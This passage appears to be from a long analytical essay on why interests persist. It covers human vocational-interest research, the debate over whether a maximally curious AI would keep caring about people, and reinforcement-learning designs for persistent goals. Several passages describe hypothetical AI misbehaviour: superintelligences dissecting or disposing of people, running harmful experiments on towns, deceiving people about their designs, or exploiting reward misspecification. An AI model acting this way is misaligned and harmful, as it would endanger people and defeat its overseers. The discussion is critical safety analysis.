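To learn whether a person's interests keep the same relative strengths, researchers have to compare that person's profile with an earlier one. In *Stability of vocational interests over 4-Year, 8-Year, and 12-Year intervals*, Swanson and Hansen calculated a separate correlation for each of 409 people who took an interest test as new college students in 1974 and again in 1986. Low and colleagues combined studies of profiles with studies of how people rank relative to one another, and found that profiles were more stable than ranks.

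Lubinski, Benbow and Ryan (1995) tested 162 gifted adolescents over a longer period, at 13 and again at 28. According to *Exploring Age and Gender Differences* (2016), the strongest interest at 13 was the same as the strongest at 28 or adjacent to it on Holland's hexagon, which places similar types side by side. This is a generous standard. Each type has two neighbours, so three of the six possible results count as a match, and random pairing would produce a match half the time if the types were equally common.

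The six types are also very broad. A woman who studies fossils at 20, takes up chess problems at 35 and reads about genetics at 50 may have had a high Investigative score all along. Her profile would look stable even though she had abandoned one pursuit after another. Even a strongly knowledge-dependent drive could produce this pattern, since it would lead her from each subject she mastered to a new, similar one. The correlations are good evidence that people keep broad preferences for decades, but they cannot show how often people keep a single pursuit that long.

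### Whether curiosity or its supports keep an interest going

One reading of the evidence is that interests last mainly because learning is rewarding and a rich subject raises new questions faster than people can answer them. Interests are already considerably stable between the ages of 12 and 18, when few people have a profession, so careers cannot be the whole explanation. *New study* (DeJong, 2026) describes research at Michigan State University that followed more than 8,000 adults for 11 years and found that vocational interests predicted important life outcomes well into adulthood.

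Murayama cites a study by Amy Wrzesniewski and colleagues of more than 10,000 military cadets. Cadets who had intrinsic motives when they joined were less likely to leave the military after the compulsory minimum period, while those with extrinsic motives, such as money, were more likely to. The motives came years before the decision, so they weren't explanations that cadets made up afterwards. But nobody assigned the motives at random, and the cadets who joined for money may have been the ones who could earn more elsewhere. An intrinsic motive for military life also covers much more than a wish to learn about it.

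On the other reading, curiosity starts an interest and other things sustain it. Skill is an obvious candidate. An experienced collector spots fossils that a beginner would miss, so he finds more with less effort. If he gave up collecting for the cello, he would be a beginner again. He also enjoys using his skill even when he isn't improving, so its attraction can outlast learning progress.

Identity can have a similar effect. Morris (2016), in *Vocational Interests in the United States*, describes vocational interests as central to a person's identity. A collector who thinks of himself as a naturalist has a reason to continue whatever he expects to find, because stopping would change how he sees himself.

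Other people can also support an interest with lessons, company and admiration, or discourage it. In the Brazilian study, which surveyed 234,857 pupils in 2021, boys scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than girls on Realistic interests in the fifth grade, 0.60 higher in the ninth and 0.88 higher in the twelfth. Social pressure could widen the gap in this way, and the study mentions gender roles and parents' expectations as possible causes, but also hormones. It surveyed different children in each grade, so it cannot show that any particular girl lost interest in machines.

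Money can both support an interest and weaken it. A salary allows a palaeontologist to spend all week on fossils. But Murayama reviews many experiments in which paying people for an enjoyable task made them less willing to continue it once the payment stopped. In a brain-scanning study by Murayama and colleagues, people played a simple game, and the striatum, part of the brain's reward network, became active even when no money was on offer. After the researchers paid people for good performance and then stopped, this activity was no longer detectable. Murayama suggests that a conspicuous outside reward can prevent people from generating their own rewards. If so, a paid career might keep someone in a subject while weakening the interest that led her there.

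Studies of vocational interests can't easily separate the two readings, mainly because people choose their surroundings. Someone who likes machines becomes a mechanic, and after forty years in the trade he still reports liking machines. His interest led him to the job, and the job gave him skill, friends, an income and a constant supply of new faults to diagnose. The correlations in Low and colleagues' analysis rise during the years when people choose their studies and start work. They might rise because interests mature, or because people's surroundings stop changing.

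In *Fit gets better*, Hanna, Briley and colleagues tracked how well people's interests matched their studies or jobs over 12 years as they moved from education into work. As the title indicates, the match improved. A match can improve because people move to jobs that suit them or because they come to like what they do, and the researchers used four methods to examine the sources of change. But choices do not always follow interests. *Stability and change in interests* (2005) followed pupils from grade 8 to grade 12 and found that in the final year their interests became less focused on people while their career choices became more focused on people.

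Self-report adds to the difficulty because the questionnaires record only what people say they like. Someone who thinks of herself as artistic may tick the artistic items at 20 and again at 40 without having painted in between. Careless answers, on the other hand, make interests look less stable than they are. A record of how people spent their free time would be more informative, especially if it named particular activities instead of broad types.

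The second reading seems more convincing for a single pursuit that lasts for decades. The children in Singapore became slightly less interested in science when nobody gave them problems, and Murayama's own formula predicts that curiosity about a fixed subject will run out. But the readings overlap, because earlier curiosity produced some of the supports. The collector acquired his skill by following one question after another, and he probably came to value fossils in the same way. His salary and colleagues are different, since he could lose both and keep all his knowledge. Even a retired palaeontologist who still goes to the beach every Sunday would not settle the matter, because he has given up only the salary and most of the colleagues. He still has his skill, his idea of himself as a naturalist, and a cliff that exposes new fossils after every storm.

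## The dispute over curiosity as a lasting goal for AI

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he argued that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would look after people if it were as curious as possible, because people are interesting. His critics doubt that this interest would last, and doubt even more that it would benefit people. Both sides rely almost entirely on argument rather than evidence, because such an AI does not exist yet.

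### Musk's argument

Musk said in an audio discussion on Twitter that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He compared people favourably with the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids. He also thought the alternatives were worse, because a company that programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, and he worried that an AI trained to be good could flip into its opposite. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Scott Alexander (2023) replied that known examples of such flips are mostly contrived, and that if they did happen, a curious AI could flip too and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

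Musk has kept curiosity as a goal for AI and added others. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that truth, beauty and curiosity were the most important things for AI, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. A few weeks later he named eternal curiosity and an appreciation of beauty as the goals of Grok, xAI's language model, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats*. SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026, and its prospectus describes Grok as a truth-seeking model, according to ChainCatcher.

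He gave a fuller version on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. An AI can understand the universe only if it exists and is curious, he told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, so it would want more intelligence in the universe, and more kinds of it. It would also want to see where humanity goes. Getting rid of people would free enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose all the information about how people might have developed. The argument has four steps:

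| Step | What Musk offers in support |
|---|---|
| xAI can build an AI whose ruling goal is to understand the universe | A mission statement and some ideas about training |
| The AI would find humanity more interesting than anything it could put in humanity's place | Comparisons with rocks and with identical robots |
| Its interest would last | The AI would want to see how humanity develops |
| It would help people prosper as well as survive | The claim that a prospering humanity is more interesting to watch |

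None of this support comes from observing an AI. Musk told Patel that he was talking about probabilities and that Grok might not adhere to its mission. In a clip quoted in The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, he says his "intuition suggests" that a maximally curious AI would be safe.

The Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI with solar panels throughout the solar system would gain almost nothing by clearing people off the planet. This supports his point about materials, but it doesn't apply to an AI whose factories are all still on Earth.

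Patel asked why the AI would find humans more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity, and that more copies of the same robot would add little. Patel pointed out that the AI could build a million different kinds of robot. An interest in variety gives the AI a reason to keep people as one kind among many. That may be all Musk expects, since he told Patel that people could not stay in charge of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

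### Learning about people and moving on

Alexander argues that an AI could find human flourishing interesting for a while, learn what there is to learn about it, and turn to something else. He gives the example of researchers who have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat will struggle before it drowns.

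Extending the observation about rats to a superintelligence is an argument by analogy. It gets some support from the formal result that an agent can gain only a bounded amount of information about a fixed question. If the AI's question is "Can people live well when nobody lacks goods and services?", a few thousand years of plenty should answer it.

Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI might dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles, and then run simulations that need few resources. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, dispose of the originals, lose interest in the simulations, and finally take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He admits that his scenarios are overdramatic. They illustrate an incentive, but he offers no evidence of how likely they are.

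### Whether a changing culture would hold its interest

A defender of Musk can reply that humanity keeps changing. People write new songs, start new religions and have children who disagree with them, so an AI that knew everything about human life in 2030 would have more to learn by 2040. Musk relies on something like this when he says that the AI would want to see where humanity goes. Linke and colleagues observed an effect that supports this argument, though only in a very small world, where their agents always had more to learn about the quantities that kept drifting.

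Whether this is enough to keep people alive depends partly on the AI's patience. Suppose an intact society gives it n bits of new information every year, while taking the society apart would give it B bits at once and nothing afterwards. With a yearly discount factor of γ, leaving the society intact is worth

n + γn + γ²n + … = n/(1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9, this comes to 10n, so the AI should dismantle the society whenever doing so would yield more than ten years of observation would. If γ is 0.99, the threshold rises to a hundred years. An AI that didn't discount the future would never dismantle the society, as long as it kept providing novelty.

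The novelty also has to be worth the resources it takes. If a simulated society uses a thousandth of the resources of a real one and gives the AI a tenth as much information, it provides a hundred times as much information per unit of resources. The defender can answer that a simulation contains only what its builder put in, so the AI would still need real people to check it against. That seems right, but the AI might need only a few people, and only occasionally.

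But suppose the reply is right that human culture never stops producing novelty, that no simulation can match it, and that the AI is patient. The AI then has a good reason to prevent human extinction, but it is still interested in people for what it can learn from them.

Information gain illustrates the difference. Suppose the AI has eight equally plausible theories about how a town would react if its water supply failed, each predicting a different reaction. Cutting off the water would reveal which theory is right and earn the AI 3 bits. If it has eight such theories about what the town would do with a year's free wages, handing out the money would also earn 3 bits. The formula doesn't count harm or benefit to the town, so the AI has no preference between the two experiments. It might well do both, in different towns. Alexander imagines a similar arrangement in which half of humanity flourishes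 and the other half suffers as a control group.

Patel said that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. But people created those zones for several reasons, including sympathy, so the zones are poor evidence for what curiosity alone would do. A sociologist who studies poverty for forty years may also want to end it, but that wish doesn't follow from curiosity about poverty.

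Musk claims that a thriving humanity is more interesting to watch. If that were true for every curious AI at every stage of its learning, curiosity would give AIs a lasting reason to want humanity to thrive. He gives no reason to think it is, and historians' interest in wars suggests that human suffering can be interesting too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concludes that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Musk told Patel that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be along for the ride.

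His more recent remarks include goals that refer to people directly. In an interview with *Tablet* magazine in December 2026, he suggested that an AI could aim to maximise humanity's overall freedom of action, according to *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) also quotes him as wanting to "imbue AI" with freedom of thought and expression. An AI with such a goal would have a reason to leave the water on, and it would still have that reason as it learned more about the town, because its learning doesn't reduce the town's freedom.

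### Exploring without valuing curiosity

Musk told Patel that an AI has to be curious to understand the universe. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenges a similar assumption in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He distinguishes three things that people call curiosity: a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and investigating until one can explain it; the drive by which evolution got humans to behave that way; and something people value for its own sake, as part of a good life. Soares argues that a capable AI will need the behaviours, but that this doesn't mean it will have the drive, let alone value curiosity for its own sake.

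He compares this with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if a truck hits it, so a competent robot rejects plans that involve walking in front of trucks. It can do so by working out the consequences, with no fear of death. In the same way, an AI that wants to cure a disease can investigate an odd result because the result may matter for the cure. Once the disease is cured, it has no further reason to investigate.

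This argument means that developers can't count on a capable AI coming to care about curiosity automatically. Because the argument is only about what is possible, it doesn't rule out an AI that values curiosity, and a developer could try to build one. Soares adds in a footnote that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

One reader of Soares's post extends the argument by comparing a kitten with a robot cat. The kitten has to play because evolution can't copy a grown cat's skills into its brain. A robot cat could receive a trained network on its first day and would not need to play. A large fleet of robots could even explore without any of them being curious. Each robot would keep acting on a single hypothesis until it succeeded or failed, and the whole fleet would learn from the result.

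Another reader expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives unless developers work to prevent it. A superintelligence may be able to plan useful exploration, but it has to reach that level first, and rewards for exploring are an effective way to learn when other rewards are scarce. The history of exploration bonuses supports this view about training, but it doesn't settle whether the finished AI would still need the drive.

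### Letting boredom fade

A contributor to another LessWrong discussion has proposed a middle course. To make an AI as capable as possible, leaving safety aside, a designer would build in boredom during its "childhood" and gradually reduce that drive to zero. By then the AI would have learned strategies for deciding when to try something new that were more flexible than the drive itself.

A count bonus fades as the agent revisits a room, but it still gives 1 for the first visit to a new room, even late in the agent's life. If the designer also multiplies the bonus by a weight that falls from 1 to 0.01 as the agent matures, the bonus for that late first visit is only 0.01. The mature agent will enter a new room if it expects to find something useful there, and otherwise will seldom do so.

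The same discussion draws a comparison with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero has no inborn aversion to losing its queen, though a programmer might think it needs one, because it learns from its games when the queen matters. This was observed in a game with fixed rules and easy practice, and applying it to curiosity is an argument rather than an observation. One participant objected that situations change, and that a rescue robot without curiosity might never notice the fire hose in a burning house. The reply was that a sufficiently intelligent robot would recognise this weakness as readily as its critics do and correct for it.

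The burning house example also raises a safety concern. A robot that values curiosity for its own sake might want to save the person inside but also want to see how people behave when they are on fire. A robot that explores only to help has no such conflict. On this view, curiosity is a temporary aid, and any lasting goal must be a different one that the AI acquires while its curiosity is still strong. The proposal doesn't explain how the AI would acquire that goal.

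### What a passing reward might leave behind

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner rejects an assumption behind most of the dispute so far, that the reward is the AI's goal. He argues that reward changes an agent during training by strengthening the computations that led to the reward, and that the trained agent need not want reward or have any concept of it. For example, a robot that earns reward for surprise while playing with a ball might end up wanting the ball.

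If Turner is right, a reward that passes could leave a value that stays. Whether this is even mechanically possible depends on the learning algorithm. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each action changes the network's weights by

α × r × ∇ log π(a|s),

where α is a small step size, r the reward that followed, and the last term the direction of change that would make the action more probable. When r is zero, the whole product is zero. If every reward faded away, the policy would stay exactly as it was, and a robot that had learned to approach the ball would go on approaching it.

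By contrast, a simple algorithm that learns values changes its estimate V by α(r − V) after each kick, where r is the reward. With V = 1, α = 0.1 and no further reward, the estimate falls to 0.35 after ten kicks and 0.005 after fifty, so a robot that chooses by this estimate loses interest in the ball. Practical policy-gradient methods often fall between these two cases. Many subtract the expected reward from the reward received, so a sudden loss of reward makes kicking less likely, while a slow fade may leave it almost unchanged. Rewards for other activities can also change the same weights, which is how new behaviours overwrote the simulated robot arm's lifting.

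Turner's argument applies least well to agents that calculate their expected reward before every action. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents do this, and they have no preference among actions once there is nothing left to learn. A future AI might choose its actions only partly by calculating expected reward.

Because of this distinction, an AI trained on curiosity, as Musk proposes, might come to care about people during training and not move on from them as Alexander fears. But its developers could not count on this. In a second objection, Alexander similarly argues that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the curiosity they intend. If trainers reward an AI for acting curious, and it explores jungles and icy moons, it may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. Or it may care only about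 things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate matters. Or it may like complexity, and prefer random noise to people.

The first two cases are thought experiments. The taste for noise is closer to observed behavior, since the television in Burda and colleagues' maze distracted agents that were rewarded for prediction error.

A company's stated aim for an AI may not match what the AI does. In July 2025, Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X (Fortune, 2025), although this was not a test of curiosity as a reward. When Patel asked how Grok would become truth-seeking, Musk talked about sound reasoning and testing new technology against the laws of physics. But an AI could earn rewards for rockets that fly without being curious about anything else. Patel objected that capable physicists had served the Nazi and Soviet governments,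 and that an AI could get the physics right while lying to people about its designs.

In another LessWrong exchange, one participant suggested that an agent could start with a habit of trying new things in case they are good, and later refine it to avoid experiences that would damage its existing values. As an example, he said that he was curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime. Another participant doubted this, and expected the habit to keep pushing an AI towards whatever behaviour its training rewards, including manipulation. Neither cited experimental evidence.

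### Telling a value from a habit

Hardly any observations bear directly on whether a fading reward can leave a lasting value. Some people start running to lose weight and keep running long after they have lost it, which suggests that it can, but they may have found new rewards in running. The playroom agent of Singh and colleagues kept its skill with the light switch, but used it as a means to other rewards. The count-bonus agents of Villalobos-Arias and colleagues still wandered at the end of training, but their bonus had not fully faded.

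A better experiment would train two groups of agents in the same rooms, with a simulated animal in one corner. Both groups would meet the animal equally often, but only one would earn a novelty bonus for interacting with it. The experimenter would then remove the bonus, train both groups on an unrelated task for a long time, and move the animal behind a heavy door in a different room. An agent with only a habit would walk to the old corner, while one that had come to value the animal would open the door, even though it already knew how the animal behaves and would earn nothing by doing so.

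Researchers could also look for the value inside the network. Musk told Patel that xAI was working on "debuggers" to trace an AI's mistakes or attempts at deception, down to single artificial neurons if necessary, and he credited the AI company Anthropic with good work on this. In the animal experiment, researchers might use such a tool to locate the agent's representation of the animal and switch it off. If the agent then stopped opening the door but could still open doors for other purposes, that would be evidence that it had been going there for the animal.

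## Agent designs that could make a pursuit persist

Several designs could keep a robot opening a heavy door to reach an animal it already understands, even as its intrinsic reward fades. A designer could have the robot choose goals by one rule and pursue them by another, or commit it to a chosen goal until it finishes. She could give it a drive that learning doesn't use up, such as a need to keep its battery charged. She could also give the animal itself a lasting value, through instruction or the robot's own experience. Researchers have built some of these designs and only described others. Their tests mostly measure how well an agent learns, not how long it stays with a pursuit.

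### Choosing a goal and then pursuing it

An agent can choose its goals by a changing rule and still pursue each one for a fixed reward. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes an agent with two levels. The upper level chooses a goal, such as a square in a maze, and the lower level earns 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else. As long as the goal stays the same, the lower level faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Gershman notes that one could instead put everything into a single augmented state. But an agent that has fixed its goal can learn a policy over a much smaller set of states.

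An upper level that simply maximised value would keep choosing the nearest achievable goal. Gershman's rule favours goals that will turn out better than the agent expects. The attraction of a goal is

U = V − V̂,

where V is the true value of pursuing it (the discounted reward the agent will actually get) and V̂ is the agent's current estimate. He calls this quantity expected prediction error. At each step, the prediction error is r + γV̂′ − V̂, where V̂′ is the estimate for the next state. When the agent adds up the discounted errors without changing its estimates, all the estimates cancel except the first.

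Suppose a goal has a true value of 0.8 and the agent's estimate is 0.3. The attraction is 0.5, and it falls to 0 once the estimate is right. An extended version of the rule gives value itself a weight α:

αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂).

With α = 0.2, some attraction remains:

| Agent's estimate | Attraction | Attraction with a weight of 0.2 on value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
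| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |

Gershman wants a goal's attraction to fall once the agent achieves it. One of his criteria for a good rule is that the agent should then move on quickly, so that it covers many goals. He compares the effect to hedonic adaptation in people.

The remaining 0.16 never disappears, but it is too weak to keep the agent on one goal. A new goal with the same true value and an estimate of 0.3 has an attraction of 0.56, so the agent will leave the old goal for it. Once there are no new goals, the agent chooses by value alone, and it again prefers near goals. With γ = 0.9, and if each pursuit ends on arrival, a goal two steps away has a value of 0.81 and a goal twenty steps away has a value of 0.12. Their lasting attractions are 0.16 and 0.02. The agent would therefore settle on whatever was easiest to reach and never finish a long project such as building a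 boat.

The agent has a better chance of persisting if it doesn't choose another goal until the pursuit is over. The goal's attraction may then drop from 0.5 to 0.1 during the pursuit without affecting the lower level, which still earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. Gershman acknowledges that such an agent may persevere with unpromising goals, as the players of the fishing game did. He thinks this can be useful when many goals compete for attention, computing power is scarce or rewards are rare. But the formula for attraction doesn't determine how long the agent should wait before choosing again, so someone has to set that separately.

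The agent also doesn't know V (if it did, it could correct its estimate at once), so it has to predict which goals will surprise it pleasantly. Gershman offers arguments and parallels with psychology but no simulations, and he says in the revised text that the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

### Goals chosen by learning progress

Working agents with separate goal selection often choose by learning progress. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, trained a simulated robot arm on four kinds of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing a cube at a point in space, and stacking two cubes. The arm regularly tested itself on each kind. Its progress LP was the change in its success rate between earlier and later tests, and it chose kind i with probability

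ε/N + (1 − ε)|LPᵢ|/Σ|LPⱼ|,

where N is the number of kinds and ε is the share of choices it made at random. Suppose ε is 0.4, and progress is 0.3 on pushing, 0.1 on placing and zero on the other two. The arm then chooses pushing 55% of the time, placing 25%, and reaching and stacking 10% each. It keeps the chosen goal for one attempt and then chooses again.

In the run that Colas and colleagues show in detail, the arm concentrated on reaching, then pushing, then placing and stacking. At around episode 80,000, it began to fail at placing. The formula uses the absolute value of progress, so the arm favours a task whose success rate is falling as much as one whose rate is rising, and it returned to practising placing. In a separate experiment with ten runs per condition, the researchers shifted the arm's perception of one cube. Arms that followed learning progress regained 95% of their earlier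 performance after 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for arms that chose at random.

The arm returned to placing because it had lost the skill, not out of loyalty to the task. If it had kept the skill, it would have practised placing only when it chose that task at random. Colas and colleagues mention one other cause of persistence, which they consider a flaw. The arm estimates its progress with moving averages, which lag behind its actual progress, so it keeps practising tasks for a while after mastering them.

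The researchers supplied the four kinds of goal, and four are easy to track. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model 25,000 goals in a text game about plants and animals. A typical goal is to grow a lion, which requires the right objects in the right order. About 80% of the goals were impossible because something necessary was missing. The agent couldn't test itself on every goal, so it learned to predict its success from the goal's wording. It estimated its progress by comparing its current predictions with older ones. In eight runs of 500,000 episodes, it mastered every category of possible goal. The only other method tested that did as well relied on groups of goals defined by experts.

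Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals partway through training. In one test, they did this while the agent was quickly learning to grow carnivores. The agent recognised the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and carried on with those, so its pursuit had become attached to a kind of goal rather than any particular one. This is the closest any of these agents comes to an enduring interest, but it would presumably end once the agent had mastered growing carnivores.

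In another test, the agent had mastered grasping objects and growing plants and was making no progress on anything, so learning progress gave it no basis for choosing between goals. To find something new, it had to choose goals at random, and fewer than one in a hundred involved animals. The agent with expert groups recovered faster, partly because all the impossible goals were in a single group, which made them easy to avoid.

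### Rules for keeping a goal

These agents already have a weak commitment rule, since they keep each goal for one attempt. A stronger rule would keep a goal until the agent reaches it or another stated condition is met. The options framework, a standard engineering tool, provides part of this. An option is a routine, such as harvesting a patch of fruit trees, that controls the agent's movements until a termination condition holds. Gershman points out that choosing an option doesn't change what the agent finds rewarding, whereas choosing a goal in his framework does. He compares choosing a goal to having a baby, which changes what a person finds rewarding.

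An agent can be far more likely to finish what it starts if it sticks to a plan. Inq, which chooses its plan again every turn, almost never completes a three-step expedition. If it had to finish every expedition it began, it could complete one for every 36 turns on which it was free to start one, but it would earn less task reward.

The main difficulty is deciding when the agent may give up. If it can stop only when it reaches its goal, it will pursue an impossible goal forever. In Gaven and colleagues' game, an agent that chose its first goal at random would have an 80% chance of picking an impossible one. A time limit prevents this, but a 100-day limit would also stop the agent from finishing a boat that takes 300 days to build. The designer could instead let the agent give up after a month without progress. For a boat, progress should be measured by how much has been built, because a skilled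 builder may learn nothing new from the last forty planks.

A designer can also make the agent switch goals only when another goal is better by some margin. Suppose the current goal's attraction has fallen to 0.1 and a new goal's is 0.5. The agent switches if the margin is 0.3 but stays if it is 0.45. The margin acts like the persistence bias that Holton and colleagues measured in people. The agent keeps switching between goals if the margin is too small and ignores real improvements if it is too large.

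A commitment rule of this kind holds an agent to a goal only until the goal is reached. Once the builder finishes her boat, the rule gives her no reason to build another. The pursuit can continue indefinitely only if the goal can never be finished, such as keeping a garden weeded or visiting as many pubs as possible. Gershman cites Bruce Masters, who in 2014 held the record for the most pubs visited (46,495), to show that people choose such goals more or less arbitrarily but then pursue them doggedly. A designer who wants lasting pursuit therefore has to choose a goal that can't be finished, as well as a rule for keeping it.

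Neither Colas and colleagues nor Gaven and colleagues compared short commitments with long ones, so their results can't show how much a commitment rule adds.

### Control instead of knowledge

An agent's empowerment, or control over what happens next, is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where I is the number of bits that the agent's action A gives about the next state S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state s. If nothing happens by chance, this is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different next states the agent can bring about. A grid cell with four distinct moves has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, where two moves lead to new cells and the other two leave the agent where it is, there are three possible outcomes and 1.58 bits. On ice that sends the agent in a random direction whatever it does, empowerment is zero.

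The thousandth visit to the open cell still earns an empowerment reward of 2 bits, while a count bonus would have fallen to 0.03. Belikov emphasises that empowerment depends on the state, how the environment works and the available actions, not on the agent's policy. The world and the agent's body therefore determine which states are attractive, and learning doesn't make those states less attractive.

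However, an agent has to estimate its empowerment, and the estimate does change with learning. In one common method, the agent trains a model to infer which action it took from the states before and after. Its reward is

r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s),

where q is the probability the model gives to the action actually taken, and π is the probability with which the agent chose it. Suppose the agent chooses among the four moves at random, so π is 0.25. At first the model is only guessing, q is also 0.25, and the reward is zero. Once the model can tell the moves apart, q is 1 and the same move earns 2 bits. The reward is non-stationary during training, but it rises and then levels off instead of fading. On average, it never exceeds the true empowerment. It can also be much too low, since an agent that always moves left earns nothing even with a perfect model.

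The estimate also depends on what counts as a different state. If the agent's camera can't distinguish the northern cell from the southern one, the open cell offers three distinguishable outcomes, or 1.58 bits. With a camera that can tell them apart, it offers four outcomes, or 2 bits. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that an agent should measure its control over its own knowledge. In the paper's example, an agent keeps a library of routines for playing melodies, such as repeating a note or playing an arpeggio. A library scores highly if the agent can predictably rework it into many different libraries. This is still only a proposal, but it would make the reward depend on the agent's knowledge again, so the target could move as the library grew.

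A drive for control can keep an agent in one place without leading it to do anything useful. A dial with 1,024 settings offers 10 bits, five times as much as the open cell, and Belikov expects such agents to get stuck on controllable objects with many states. An agent with a notebook might fill it with random symbols, because each symbol leaves a lasting and predictable trace of what the agent chose. The dial is a lasting but useless target, as the fair coin was for an agent rewarded for prediction error.

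This drive can fail to reward long projects. Suppose a lamp lights only if an agent's two presses of a button differ. The first press has no visible effect. If the agent made it at random and doesn't remember it, the second press alone gives no information about the lamp either. The agent's control over the lamp is therefore zero when measured one step at a time, but one bit when measured over both presses, which together determine whether the lamp lights. To value preparatory steps like the first press, the agent has to measure its control over several steps at once.

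Belikov doubts that changing an agent's reward alone can keep it from getting stuck, and suggests changing the environment. Every action would use energy, low energy would make the agent's movements unreliable, and certain places would restore its energy. The agent would then have to leave the dial from time to time. This proposed experiment has a weakness if the aim is to free the agent permanently, because after recharging, the agent would still have a strong incentive to return to the dial.

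### Needs that return

Energy can also be a drive in its own right. In the homeostatic theory that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014, an animal earns reward by bringing its body closer to a set point, an ideal level of something such as water or temperature. In its simplest form,

r = D − D′,

where D is the distance from the set point before an action and D′ the distance after it. Suppose the ideal water level is 100 and the animal is at 60. A drink that adds 10 earns 10. At 100, the same drink takes the animal past the set point and costs it 10.

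So this reward changes for the same action in the same place, as curiosity does. It has the same form as information gain, with distance in place of entropy. The algebra that turned information gain into a penalty on remaining uncertainty also turns this reward into a penalty, at each step, of (1 − γ) times the thirsty animal's distance from its set point. But unlike the agent's uncertainty about a key it has found, the animal's thirst returns by evening.

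*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) describes a need of this kind for a robot. The value of touching the charger is 1 minus the battery level, so it is 0.7 when the battery is at 0.3 and 0.1 when it is at 0.9. Away from the charger, the value is zero. The designer fixes this rule, and ordinary use renews the need by draining the battery. Whenever its battery was low, this robot would pass the behavioural test for a persistent goal, at least for its charger.

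Such a need can sustain only the activities that meet it. It will not keep a robot playing the violin, and a fully charged robot has no reason to stay at the charger. The robot comes from a scenario that Baldassarre and colleagues imagined, not from an experiment.

### A purpose supplied by someone else

A robot's built-in needs can concern the outside world as well as its battery. Baldassarre and colleagues use "purpose" for what a person wants from a robot and "desire" for the robot's internal version of it. A desire is a need if the designer builds it in, and a mission if the robot learns it from a user. Desires are general, so the robot has to work out which arrangement satisfies them in each place. For example, "fruit sorted into different containers" might mean bananas in a basket in one kitchen and pears on a plate in another.

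In this framework, the robot gives each outcome a fixed value, but the priorities of its desires can change. Suppose sorted fruit has a value of 0.9 and both fruit and charging have a priority of 0.5. The robot multiplies value by priority, so the fruit scores 0.45, and charging scores more only when the battery falls below 0.1. The robot then leaves to recharge and comes back, because recharging has not changed the value of sorted fruit. If a user doubles the fruit's priority to 1, its score rises to 0.9. Charging can never score more than 0.5, so the robot will work until its battery is flat. Baldassarre and colleagues list this kind of arbitration between desires as an open problem for their framework. For safety, they suggest a strict order, in which the robot must fully satisfy a desire not to hurt people before a cleaning mission can influence it.

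They also consider a robot that learns the wrong mission. If a user wants toys off the floor but the robot learns to put small objects in a box, it will keep boxing up the user's keys. A curious robot would eventually lose interest in the keys, but one with a fixed desire would repeat the mistake until someone corrected it.

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) tested a user-supplied purpose on a simulated robot arm. The arm was on a table with three cubes (red, green and blue) and two boxes. A user asked it, for example, to learn to manipulate blue objects, and a language model picked the relevant objects from a list of what the robot could see. The arm then started close to a relevant object and received three equally weighted rewards: for novelty, for having its gripper within 15 centimetres of the object,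 and for lifting the object at least 5 centimetres. Only the novelty reward fades as the arm learns.

Cartoni and colleagues then gave the arm pictures of results to achieve. With the cube that matched its purpose, the arm did clearly better than arms that had explored without a purpose. It learned to pick up the cube and put it in the correct box, although its own rewards did not require this. The other arms had not started to learn to do so. With the cube that didn't match, it did somewhat worse than the other arms. The averages for the arms with a purpose come from only three training runs per condition.

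The experiment shows that a fixed addition to the reward can direct curiosity towards one object, but not how long the arm would stay with that object. Cartoni and colleagues measured what the arm could do, not where it spent its time, and they changed its starting position as well as its rewards. The design could also fail because, under the formula, once novelty has gone the arm gets the most reward by holding the blue cube in the air indefinitely. It would then persist in a behaviour that users would not consider manipulating blue objects.

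### Values that come from experience

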